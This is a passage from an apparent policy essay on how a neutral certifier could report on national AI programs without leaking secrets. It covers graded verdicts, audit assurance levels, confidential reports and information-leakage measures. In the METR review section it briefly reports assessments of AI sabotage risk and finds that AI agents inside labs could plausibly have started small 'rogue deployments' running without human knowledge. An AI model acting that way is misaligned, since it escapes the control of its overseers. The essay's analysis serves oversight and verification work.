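The directive's other rule suits certification better. Analysts may state a confidence level, based on the quantity and quality of their sources and the logic of the argument, but not in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. For Harrow, the certifier might write: "A breach is very unlikely. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because nine days of logs are missing." If it wrote "We have low confidence that a breach is very unlikely", a hurried reader could think a breach was rather likely.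 ODNI also asks analysts, where appropriate, to name what would make them more or less certain, which at Harrow would be recovering the missing logs.

These rules are for analysts who write for their own government and whose readers can ask what they meant, as the State Department official did. A certifier would have another reason to prefer numbers, because it would write for governments that distrust each other and perhaps the certifier, and some would read its statements in translation.

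### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most developed scale for the depth of an inspection, with four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI companies. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

| Level | Length | What the auditors assume | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks | What the company says is largely true | Any intentional concealment |
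| 2 (moderate) | Months | Their samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The company may be trying hard to deceive them | Entirely new tricks, tampering in the hardware supply chain, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

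The inspection of Harrow would be near level 2, since the certifier saw detailed records but assumed there was no fifth data center. Auditors could expect to find a large undisclosed training run only at level 3 or above, and even then they would need a good account of where all the computing power went.

Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 to connect company auditing with the verification of arms control agreements, and they describe its results as "treaty-grade". They think governments may need it to verify US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety and security standards. It suits such an agreement because its auditors assume, as a rival would, that the other side has ample resources and is looking for ways to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would each do their own checks. They would make unannounced inspections, take some chips apart to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers who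 report unaccounted computing power, and attack their own monitoring equipment to find its weak points. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume good faith, so a clean result would do little to reassure a rival that fears deception.

These levels measure how thoroughly inspectors checked a program, not how well it complied. If inspectors with full access found a training run at twice the permitted limit, Harrow would fail at level 4, and the high level would make that finding more convincing. Another program could pass at level 1 because nobody had looked hard.

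Leaving out the level also causes problems. Desai points out that two companies could fulfill the White House accord with assessments of vastly different rigor, and that customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 1 was achievable immediately and level 2 by mid-2026 with some investment. They judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. If significant investment began soon, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for a level 1 audit and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, which is trivial for a government that fears a war. Technology and access are harder problems than money, and a state would be harder to audit than a company because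 it controls the police, the courts and the border that inspectors have to cross. For now, an honest graded statement about a national program would have to carry a low assurance level.

### Graded reviews of AI companies

Outside reviewers already write graded conclusions about AI companies. The clearest examples come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and reviews the risk reports that the company Anthropic writes about its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the graded claim that the risk from sabotage by two of Anthropic's models was "very low but not negligible". In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with the same wording for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, although it found several supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major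 incident.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes further in judging the conclusion separately from the evidence. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR graded the main claims in the argument separately for analytical rigor, adequacy of information and its own agreement. It recorded "Agree" on the central claim because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, but it found significant problems with the rigor and thought that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish the claim. A pass/fail verdict would have either hidden the weakness of Anthropic's case or suggested a danger that METR did not see.

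A badly chosen scale can make a graded answer uninformative, as one of METR's complaints shows. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which METR pointed out could mean anything from 0% to 50%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

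Some of the reviews also disclose their depth, which amounts to stating an assurance level without calling it one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as "relatively lightweight" and explains that it used only Anthropic's internal report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A rule requiring a yes-or-no verdict on the threshold would have forced METR to choose one despite its uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence withheld from the public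 had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have the conclusion and the degree of doubt but little of the supporting evidence. A state that received a graded statement would be in much the same position.

Reviewers can also grade how serious a problem might be. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust. A certifier could likewise report that Harrow might have gone slightly over the compute limit but could not have exceeded it tenfold.

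These reviews show that experts can write useful graded conclusions about AI, but they are weaker evidence that a rival would find such conclusions reassuring. METR's "low" and "plausible" are as open to different readings as Kent's "serious possibility". The companies also took part voluntarily, and nobody was going to use the results to decide whether to attack them.

### Haggling, middle grades and downgrades

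An inspected state would benefit from each step up the scale, so it might bargain over every one. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 research claims shows how this could begin. In an updated version, METR removed one significant issue and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to revise its report. The significant issue was well founded, because Anthropic had written that no survey participant believed the model met the threshold, when one participant had never directly answered the question. METR published both versions and explained the differences, and a certifier could do the same.

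States also have an incentive to haggle under pass/fail, but it is concentrated at the cutoff. Under Harrow's rule, an argument that lowers the estimate from 16% to 14% turns a fail into a pass, whereas on a percentage scale it gains the state two points. Pass/fail has a real advantage only where a machine produces the verdict, as with the plutonium measurements, because nobody can change the result by arguing.

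A percentage may also look more precise than it is. To test whether a certifier's estimate of 10% was right, somebody would have to learn the truth about many similar programs. The certifier could give a range such as 5–15%, but a recipient whose threshold is 10% would then be unsure what to do.

A middle grade can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Kent describes an old scale for grading intelligence reports that separated the two, with 3 meaning "possibly true" and 6 meaning "cannot be judged". A certifier could likewise put inconclusive verdicts in a separate category outside the scale. Numerical probabilities would help with the other verdicts, but the words around them would still matter. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet calling it "improbable" makes it sound much less so. A rival that would attack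 if the chance of a breach reached 25% could therefore have reason to attack over a breach the certifier called "improbable".

The last objection is that a fall of one grade would itself attract political attention. If the chance of a breach rose from 4% to 6%, the ODNI phrase would change from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", and a hostile politician could present this as a warning. A grade might also fall without any new suspicion. Brundage and colleagues envisage that a level 3 certification would automatically degrade after a material change, which for a national program might be the opening of a new data center.

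A certifier could limit the damage by giving percentages, which have no category boundaries to cross, and by following ODNI's rule that analysts explain how a judgment differs from the previous one. The certifier should say whether a breach has become more likely or its checking has become less complete. Small changes can also be useful warnings. If three successive reports put the chance of a breach at 4%, 9% and 14%, the two governments have time to arrange a closer inspection, whereas under Harrow's pass rule they would hear "pass" three times and then perhaps "fail". The rival could also use that time to prepare an attack.

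## The case for fuller confidential reports to selected states

A government told only that "the chance of a breach is 10%" has to trust the certifier's estimate, and it may refuse to do so when deciding whether to start a war. A confidential report would let its officials examine the evidence themselves, under secrecy rules meant to keep the details from spreading.

### Checking the certifier's work

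In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson study what a state does when it has secret evidence that another state is breaking international rules. It can remove the sensitive details, which intelligence agencies call scrubbing, and publish only the conclusion. Carnegie and Carson argue that this usually works badly. Other governments can't check the claim or use it to look for more evidence, and they suspect manipulation because the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome.

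A neutral certifier has less of a stake, so it should attract less suspicion. The rival may still doubt that the certifier is competent or honest. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a breach at Harrow at 30% and then hears the certifier's figure of 10%. Let *t* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the certifier is reliable. If the certifier is unreliable, the rival has learned nothing and stays at 30%. Its new estimate is

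t × 10% + (1 − t) × 30%

A rival with an attack threshold of 25% waits if t is above 0.25, so even a certifier it mostly distrusts can persuade it to wait, but a rival with a threshold of 12% waits only if t is above 0.9. Seeing the evidence therefore matters most to governments that would attack on slight suspicion, because they must trust the certifier almost completely before its figure changes their decision.

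The details also help a rival interpret its own intelligence. If the rival has only the certifier's 10% estimate, the intercepted message about a "big run" could raise its own estimate to 36% and lead it to attack. Suppose the message also gives a starting time, 2 a.m. on the fourth of the nine days with missing logs. A confidential report would include the power readings for that night. If they show no change at 2 a.m., the message probably refers to something else, and the rival's estimate stays near 10%. If they climb steeply at exactly that time, the rival has found something the certifier had no reason to notice, since customer traffic also makes power use rise and fall. If the rival judges the message and the matching climb together to be twenty times as likely with a breach as without one, the odds of a breach become 20 to 9, or 69%.

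The power readings could therefore prevent an attack or provoke one. The rival could get the same benefit by giving the message to the certifier, but only if it trusted the certifier to protect its source.

### A draft treaty that forbids withholding

The clearest AI example is the full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations from member states and coordinate inspections. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the body.

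Article X requires the technical body to give those two governments "all information it receives or generates", including declarations, reports, monitoring data, inspection results and registers. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from either of them. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on verification based on their own analysis. The Council decides by consensus, so either government could presumably block a finding against itself, and in practice each would judge the other from the same files.

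The files would be detailed. Every member would register each cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, and members would update it at least every 90 days. Before any training run above 10²² operations, a member would also have to show the technical body all the training code and data.

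Other members have no comparable right to the files, but the Council may invite selected members to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they need to take part.

The draft does set some limits on how information is handled. The division that gathers the information must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and staff who examine training data work under supervision, with a log of what they open. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site. After a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, inspectors pass on to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. This last limit fits with the ban on withholding only if the inspectors do the filtering themselves, because Washington and Beijing are both entitled to any fact once it is in the technical body's files.

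Article XII would also allow both recipients to attack in some circumstances. A member with credible evidence of forbidden work toward superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. It should try other measures first unless time is short, and it must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop. It could use the chip register to find targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage. They want chips gathered where other states can watch and disable them, and they expect that prospect to discourage cheating. A state that agreed to certification because it feared an attack might find this hard to accept.

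### A short document for everyone and a long one for a few

Established certification schemes often divide their findings between two documents. One example is the Common Criteria, an international arrangement under which governments recognize other countries' security certificates for computer products. Another is SOC reporting, in which accountants report on service providers, such as cloud companies, under standards from the American accounting profession. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits of AI companies.

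| Scheme | What everyone can read | What selected readers get | Who the selected readers are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Criteria | The certificate and a certification report | A technical report with the laboratory's evidence and test results | Mainly the national body that supervises the laboratory |
| SOC reports | SOC 3: the auditor's opinion and a brief account of the system | SOC 2: the controls, the auditor's tests and the results | Customers, business partners and regulators, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
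| Brundage and colleagues | A summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair | The full report | The board, relevant executives and some regulators; other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version |

The Common Criteria are the closest match to certification between states, because a government may rely on a foreign certificate without reading the technical report behind it. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognize certificates up to assurance level 4, on a scale that runs to 7, if the evaluation used requirements developed by an approved international community. Otherwise, they treat any certificate above level 2 as level 2. These limits may partly reflect a wish to keep evaluations comparable, but even governments on good terms do not automatically rely on one another's certificates for the most thorough checks.

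SOC 2 reports show why a reader might want the details. Suppose the auditor found that three former employees could still log in a month after leaving. One customer might accept that risk while another moved its data elsewhere. Neither could make that decision from a SOC 3 report, which leaves out the test results. Similarly, two rivals with different attack thresholds would react differently to Harrow's missing logs.

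If a certifier issues both a public and a confidential report, the public one may be more flattering. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company write the public summary, but the auditor must attest that it is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. They also want the full report to contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. A certifier could adopt all of these rules. It might publish its 10% figure for Harrow, send the rival the full findings, and attest that the two documents are consistent.

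These schemes are weak evidence that a state could safely give the fuller report to a rival. A customer that leaks a SOC 2 report risks a lawsuit, and it usually wants its supplier to stay in business. No court could punish a rival government for misusing a report, and that government might exploit any weakness the report described.

### Data for all members and no verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) shares its evidence more widely and leaves the conclusions to its members. The treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. But the organization already runs a worldwide network of sensors and sends the results to the states that have signed.

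The treaty's protocol gives all members equal access to all the network's data, raw or processed (CTBTO, 2023). The organization's data center scores how well each event fits the criteria for a natural or non-nuclear cause, but final judgment on what the event was "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". If a member asked for an on-site inspection after the treaty took effect, every member would receive the inspectors' report. A council of member states would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Putting the CTBT into Practice*.

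In February 2026, the shared evidence was too faint to settle a dispute over an alleged nuclear test. The United States accused China of secretly carrying out the test on June 22, 2020. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, said on February 6 that its monitoring network had detected nothing on the alleged test date with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion (JIIA, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). After more questions from the media, he said on February 17 that the network had picked up two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). They were too weak to identify, since the network can recognize nuclear explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upward. The organization added that nobody could confidently assess the cause from this data alone (NPR, 2026).

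But Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything other than an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. China called the accusation groundless. An outside analyst told NPR that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

Access to the data did not bring the two governments to agreement, but it let people outside the dispute examine the American claim. The episode also suggests that people will still ask for a verdict from a body that has no power to give one. Journalists wanted to know whether China had tested a weapon, and Floyd had to choose words that could sound like an answer.

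Giving everyone equal access would expose much more in the case of AI. Seismic sensors pick up vibrations that reach other countries anyway, whereas Harrow's logs and power readings come from inside its data centers. Another part of the protocol would suit AI better. It lets a member install its own software at the protocol's data center, or have the center apply the member's screening criteria to the results. A rival could likewise write its own tests for Harrow's logs, have the certifier run them, and receive only the results. This would let the rival check the certifier's reasoning without holding the logs, although its choice of tests might reveal what it suspected and how it knew.

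### Who should read the report

The rival is the obvious reader, because the certifier is trying to influence its decision. But the rival is both the state that most needs reassurance and the one most likely to attack. In the base case, a report that shows where to strike lowers the attack threshold from 25% to 21%, so the rest of the report has to reduce suspicion enough to offset this.

Reciprocity offers some protection against misuse. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, Washington and Beijing would each hold the other's files, so each could respond in kind. The protection is weaker if one program is far ahead, because its files are worth more.

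The certifier could instead report to one of the rival's allies, which would study the details and tell the rival whether to worry. Intelligence services already share secrets on the condition that the receiving service passes nothing on without permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest using this practice to protect some of their treaty's information. It suits friendly services because a service that breaks the condition may stop receiving secrets. An ally of the rival would have much less reason to keep the inspected state's secrets, particularly if it read something alarming. The inspected state should probably assume that the rival will read whatever the ally reads. An ally that expected to suffer in a war might still help by urging restraint.

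A neutral state has little use for a list of targets, though it might want the training methods. It may also lack analysts who could find a mistake in the certifier's work, and the rival would have to trust the neutral state's word much as it had to trust the certifier's. Carnegie and Carson describe a similar mismatch in nuclear diplomacy. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a suspected weapons program, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to act on it.

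A small panel of cleared experts may be the best compromise. The rival would nominate them, and the inspected state could object to individuals. They would read the full report in a guarded room and take no copies. If the rival had briefed them on its intelligence beforehand, they could compare the time in the intercepted message with the power readings. They would then send home one agreed sentence, perhaps that they had examined the evidence and accepted the certifier's estimate. The rival's leaders would get no more detail than a graded statement provides, but they would get it from people they had nominated.

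The arrangement depends on what the experts say when they get home. They would remember which data center was the largest, though not nine days of power readings, and their government could order them to talk. If they kept their promise of confidentiality, they might be unable to persuade a skeptical minister who asked for their reasons.

Treaty drafters disagree about whether a rival's own people should take part in inspections. The test-ban treaty bars nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state from an inspection team, which protects the team's impartiality. In Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations begins. This gives each rival a witness it trusts, but it also puts each rival's employees inside the other's data centers.

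### Keeping secrets to learn more

Confidentiality also affects how much evidence the certifier receives. Carnegie and Carson point out that governments often keep quiet about violations they know of. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials recognized that publicity would help rally other countries, but they withheld what they knew. Publishing intelligence tends to show the target how the state obtained it. When the United States revealed its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it won support for its position, but an internal assessment the next year concluded that the disclosures had damaged its ability to collect intelligence.

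Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can ease this problem by taking a state's evidence in confidence, having its experts check it against other sources, and publishing its conclusions without the sensitive parts. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they found that IAEA member states shared more intelligence once the agency could protect it better, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their book credits the end of the Cold War with making the agency's reforms politically possible, but the end of the Cold War may also have reduced secret nuclear work in other ways.

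A certifier that could keep secrets might therefore hear about the intercepted message at Harrow. It would also hear a slanted selection of evidence, because states gladly share evidence against their rivals but rarely against their friends.

This argument supports a certifier that keeps secrets, not one that passes them to a rival. In Carnegie and Carson's account, the body shares its conclusions widely and guards the details. The draft treaty's ban on withholding would make guarding them harder. If the United States told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data center, the rule, read literally, would require the body to pass the tip to China, which could then search for the source. Scher and colleagues want the body to reassure intelligence services that sharing poses little risk to their methods, so the rule seems to need an exception for intelligence. But with that exception, a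 recipient could no longer check any conclusion that depended on another state's tip.

### Leaks, excluded states and spin

Leaks may be less common than one would expect. Officials at several international bodies told Carnegie and Carson that leaks of sensitive information were rare, which they attribute partly to small staffs and habits of discretion. One official admitted that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the body's systems, but its security was still useful because it kept most other states out. This is less reassuring for a certifier of AI programs, because the governments best at hacking would probably include those the inspected states feared most.

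The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the report in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% for a panel of five and 63% for a hundred officials spread across several ministries.

States that don't receive the confidential reports may suspect the worst. Under the draft treaty, a third country would have to register its large data centers, and both Washington and Beijing could read the register. The third country would see nothing comparable about their programs unless they invited it to. If the two governments read the latest reports and said nothing, it might conclude that they were hiding each other's violations. The test-ban treaty reduces this kind of suspicion by making even technical analysis done at one member's request available to all the others.

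A recipient can also misrepresent a report that nobody else can read. After reading about Harrow, the rival's defense minister could announce that inspectors had found "nine days of unexplained activity" and leave out the 10%. The inspected state could respond only by publishing its secrets or asking the world to believe it. Outsiders would have no way to check the minister's claim, whereas they could examine the seismic evidence behind the accusation against China.

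The certifier could reserve the right to correct false statements about its findings. It could also publish a summary before sending the full report to its recipients, so that an official who exaggerated the findings would contradict a public text. The official could still claim that the summary left out the most damning passages.

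## How much each form gives away

Secrecy rules limit who reads a report, but not how much each reader learns from it. Information theory offers a way to measure that amount. A pass/fail verdict gives away very little by this measure, but even that can be enough to reveal a secret.

### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a secret X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), the recipient's uncertainty about it is the entropy

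H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A rival might know only that Harrow's largest training run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ operations. If it divides that range into 16 bands, each a quarter of an order of magnitude wide, and considers them equally likely, the entropy of its estimate is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from a simple principle: the initial uncertainty equals the information leaked plus the remaining uncertainty. The usual measure of the leaked part is mutual information,

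I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left after the recipient sees the report Y. With a limit of 10²⁶, only the lowest four bands comply. A pass, which has a 1 in 4 chance, leaves four bands, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A fail leaves twelve bands, or about 3.6 bits. The average is 3.2 bits, so the verdict conveys about 0.8 bits.

A report with k possible values can convey at most log₂ k bits (Boreale 2014, *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*). The table applies this limit to the forms a certifier might use. Its figures include the answer the recipient was meant to get, so they are upper limits on leakage.

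| Form | Possible values | Limit for one report (bits) | Limit for four reports (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass/fail | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pass, fail or inconclusive | 3 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Three separate yes-or-no lights, as on the plutonium machine | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Five grades | 5 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| A whole-number percentage | 101 | 6.7 | 26.6 |
| One page of 3,000 characters, from a set of 64 | 64³⁰⁰⁰ | 18,000 | 72,000 |

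A page of ordinary prose carries far less than the limit of 18,000 bits, but that limit is too high to protect anything. A graded statement loses its low limit as soon as the certifier adds a sentence of explanation. "Second-highest of five levels" conveys at most 2.3 bits, but adding "because nine days of logs are missing from the fourth center" reveals to the rival which center has a problem and what the problem is.

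These limits apply to averages, and a single surprising verdict can convey more. In the example above, a pass removes 2 bits of uncertainty, although the limit for pass/fail is 1 bit. Smith compares two programs that handle a secret number with 65,536 equally likely values, or 16 bits, to show how misleading averages can be. One program reveals the whole number one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, which averages 2.2 bits. The other always reveals the last 3 bits. The first leaks less on average, but someone who sees its output has about a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the number at the first try, against 1 in 8,192 for the second. A certifier that normally issued only a pass but sent out its full findings after a fail would resemble the first program. It would leak little on average but a great deal after a fail, which is the outcome an inspected state fears most.

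Subtracting uncertainties can even give a negative result for a single verdict. Suppose a rival is 87.5% sure that Harrow's largest run used 10²⁵ operations and divides the rest equally between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸. After a fail, it considers the two higher figures equally likely, so its entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 even though it has learned something important. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss an example of this kind and propose judging the guesses made before and after the answer by what is known afterwards. The rival's old guess of 10²⁵ now has no chance of being right and its new guess has a 50% chance, so the measure correctly shows a leak.

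### How a "valid" light can reveal an isotope

*Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to information barriers for nuclear inspections. A perfect barrier would not change the inspectors' beliefs about the secret, which is possible only if the answer is statistically independent of the secret. It seldom is, because the barrier measures the same object that holds the secret.

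Their example is a simulation. A genuine item contains cesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host must prove that the item is genuine while hiding which second isotope it holds, a secret worth at most 1 bit. A detector counts gamma rays in one band of energies, and the container can be in one of six states:

| Contents | Genuine? | Average counts per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
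| Nothing | No | 5 |
| Cesium and cobalt | Yes | 1,510 |
| Cesium and yttrium | Yes | 1,450 |
| Cesium only | No | 1,020 |
| Cesium and too much cobalt | No | 1,750 |
| Cesium and too much yttrium | No | 1,700 |

The barrier shows only "valid" or "invalid". In the first design, it shows "valid" if the count falls within a single range around the two genuine rates. A parameter n sets the range's width in multiples of the count's normal random variation.

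The host cannot know what the inspectors already believe, so Reinhardt and colleagues calculate the leakage for the prior beliefs that make it largest. At n ≈ 3.75, nearly 0.8 of the single secret bit leaks. Below n = 1.0, very little leaks, and the inspectors still learn a reasonable amount about whether the item is genuine.

The count rates suggest why the leak occurs even though both genuine items should turn on the same light. Suppose the inspectors have already narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with too much yttrium. With a wide range, the genuine item nearly always gives "valid" and the fake nearly always gives "invalid". When the light shows "valid", the inspectors learn that the item is genuine and also that it contains cobalt.

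A narrow range leaks less partly because it makes a worse test. With these count rates, a genuine item measured for one second would fall outside the range about half the time at n = 1, leading to a false accusation against the host. According to *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998), the host most wants to avoid this error, while the inspectors worry more about a fake that passes.

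The second design uses two ranges, one around each genuine rate. At some settings, it gives the inspectors more than 0.6 bits of information about whether the item is genuine, but it leaks a lot about the isotope at every setting. Reinhardt and colleagues warn that the numbers depend heavily on the detector, the items and the possible fakes. They want the two sides to calculate the worst case together and choose the design that minimizes it. There is no accepted standard for how much leakage is too much. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) found that nuclear verification generally lacks agreed performance measures.

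The mechanism applies to AI more directly than the numbers do. Suppose Harrow's latest model is surprisingly capable, and the rival sees two explanations: either Harrow used ordinary methods and exceeded the limit of 10²⁶ operations, or it stayed within the limit and has found much better methods. A pass rules out the first explanation, so the rival learns both that Harrow complied and that Harrow has much better methods.

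Outsiders do misjudge training compute in this way. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that people often overestimate the figure. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a certifier had passed those models at a limit of 10²⁶ operations, it would have revealed much the same fact.

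### Questions asked in turn

A rival that can choose each question after hearing the last answer can find a hidden number quickly. Suppose Harrow's largest run used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rival again knows only that the figure is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹. It asks the certifier four pass/fail questions:

| Was the run below... | Verdict | Range that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷? | Pass | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
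| 10²⁶? | Pass | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 3.2 × 10²⁵? | Fail | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| 5.6 × 10²⁵? | Pass | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.6 × 10²⁵ |

Each question halves the range on a logarithmic scale. After four questions, the rival knows the figure to within a factor of about 1.8, and after four more, the rival would know it to within about 4%.

Other yes-or-no questions reveal much less. Smith compares threshold questions with guesses at a password, where a wrong guess rules out only one possibility. A series of k threshold questions can separate 2^k cases, but k guesses can separate only k + 1. If the rival asks whether Harrow trained a specific model, four answers of "no" rule out four models and leave every other possibility open. A single question of either type reveals at most 1 bit, so the parties must look at how the questions combine.

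Such a search can happen without anyone planning it, because if the parties lower the compute limit every year as training methods improve, each new limit adds another threshold question. Verdicts tailored to each recipient's attack threshold have the same weakness. Suppose one state learns whether the chance of a breach is above 25%, another whether it is above 10%, and a third whether it is above 2.5%. If they share their verdicts, they have the equivalent of a four-level grade.

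The problem also affects confidential arrangements in which the rival writes its own tests for the certifier to run on Harrow's logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state could check that each test releases very little, perhaps only a pass or fail, and that the software running the tests could stop them from reading individual model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). These rules limit what each test reveals, but the parties would also have to limit the number of tests.

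### Refusals, delays and memories

A certifier that refuses to answer a question in order to protect a secret can reveal the secret by refusing. *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov's lecture on work by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, gives an example. Someone asks a database for the sum of three secret numbers, is told 15, and then asks for the largest. The database refuses because the answer would expose an individual number. The refusal reveals that all three numbers are 5, since any larger maximum would leave open which number it was.

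If the numbers were chip counts, in thousands, at three data centers, a certifier that gave the total and then refused to give the size of the largest would disclose the size of each. The certifier can avoid this by refusing only for reasons the person asking could work out from the earlier questions and answers. For example, it could adopt a rule that it never states the size of the largest site, but it would then refuse many questions it could have answered safely.

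An inspected state faces the same difficulty if it keeps inspectors out of a building. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that a refusal to cooperate is a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. Even if no one accuses the state, its refusal shows rivals which building matters.

Blacking out parts of a confidential report has a similar weakness, because a reader can sometimes infer the hidden entries from the visible ones, a problem Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study in databases. If the certifier blacks out the chip count for Harrow's fourth center but leaves the total and the other three counts, the reader can work it out by subtraction. Power use, cooling equipment and staff numbers would give rougher estimates.

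The certifier's timing and movements also reveal information. If its verdicts usually take two weeks and this one takes five, the rival will suspect that something went wrong, even if the verdict is a pass. If inspectors spend a day at each of three centers and nine days at the fourth, the rival learns which center to watch by satellite. A sudden visit to an undeclared warehouse shows the inspected state that somebody has a source there.

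MacArthur and colleagues list less obvious leaks from the nuclear equipment. An error message that crosses the barrier can carry secret data. Repair staff may need access to parts that have handled secrets. An inspector's film badge, worn for safety to record radiation exposure, is also a crude detector that the host does not control. An inspector's phone might pose a similar problem at a data center, because it could record sounds or signals from the machines.

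A certifier can't redact what its inspectors remember. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Such access would help a certifier find violations, but its staff would also learn which methods worked, and a good idea may be easier to remember than a table of figures. Baker and colleagues prefer fixed, automated tests to human testers for confidentiality reasons.

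### What the bits are worth

Bits measure how much a recipient learns, not how much harm the recipient could do with it. To account for harm, researchers add a gain function, which scores each action an attacker might take for each possible value of the secret. Leakage is then the increase in the attacker's expected gain from what it learns. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) notes that the method also covers attackers who profit from a partial or approximate guess, or who suffer if they guess wrong.

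Suppose a rival can strike one of Harrow's four data centers and wants to hit the one with the main training cluster. With no information, it has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. Two bits are enough to identify the right center, which raises the chance to 100%. The quarter of the year in which Harrow bought its chips can also be given in two bits, but it would not help the rival choose a target.

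Leaking training methods or the model itself does lasting damage. Limiting how many bits a certification reveals protects large secrets very well. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could extract it through quarterly verdicts. A training method might fit on a page, which is still far more than a pass or a grade can convey, but a confidential report could contain it.

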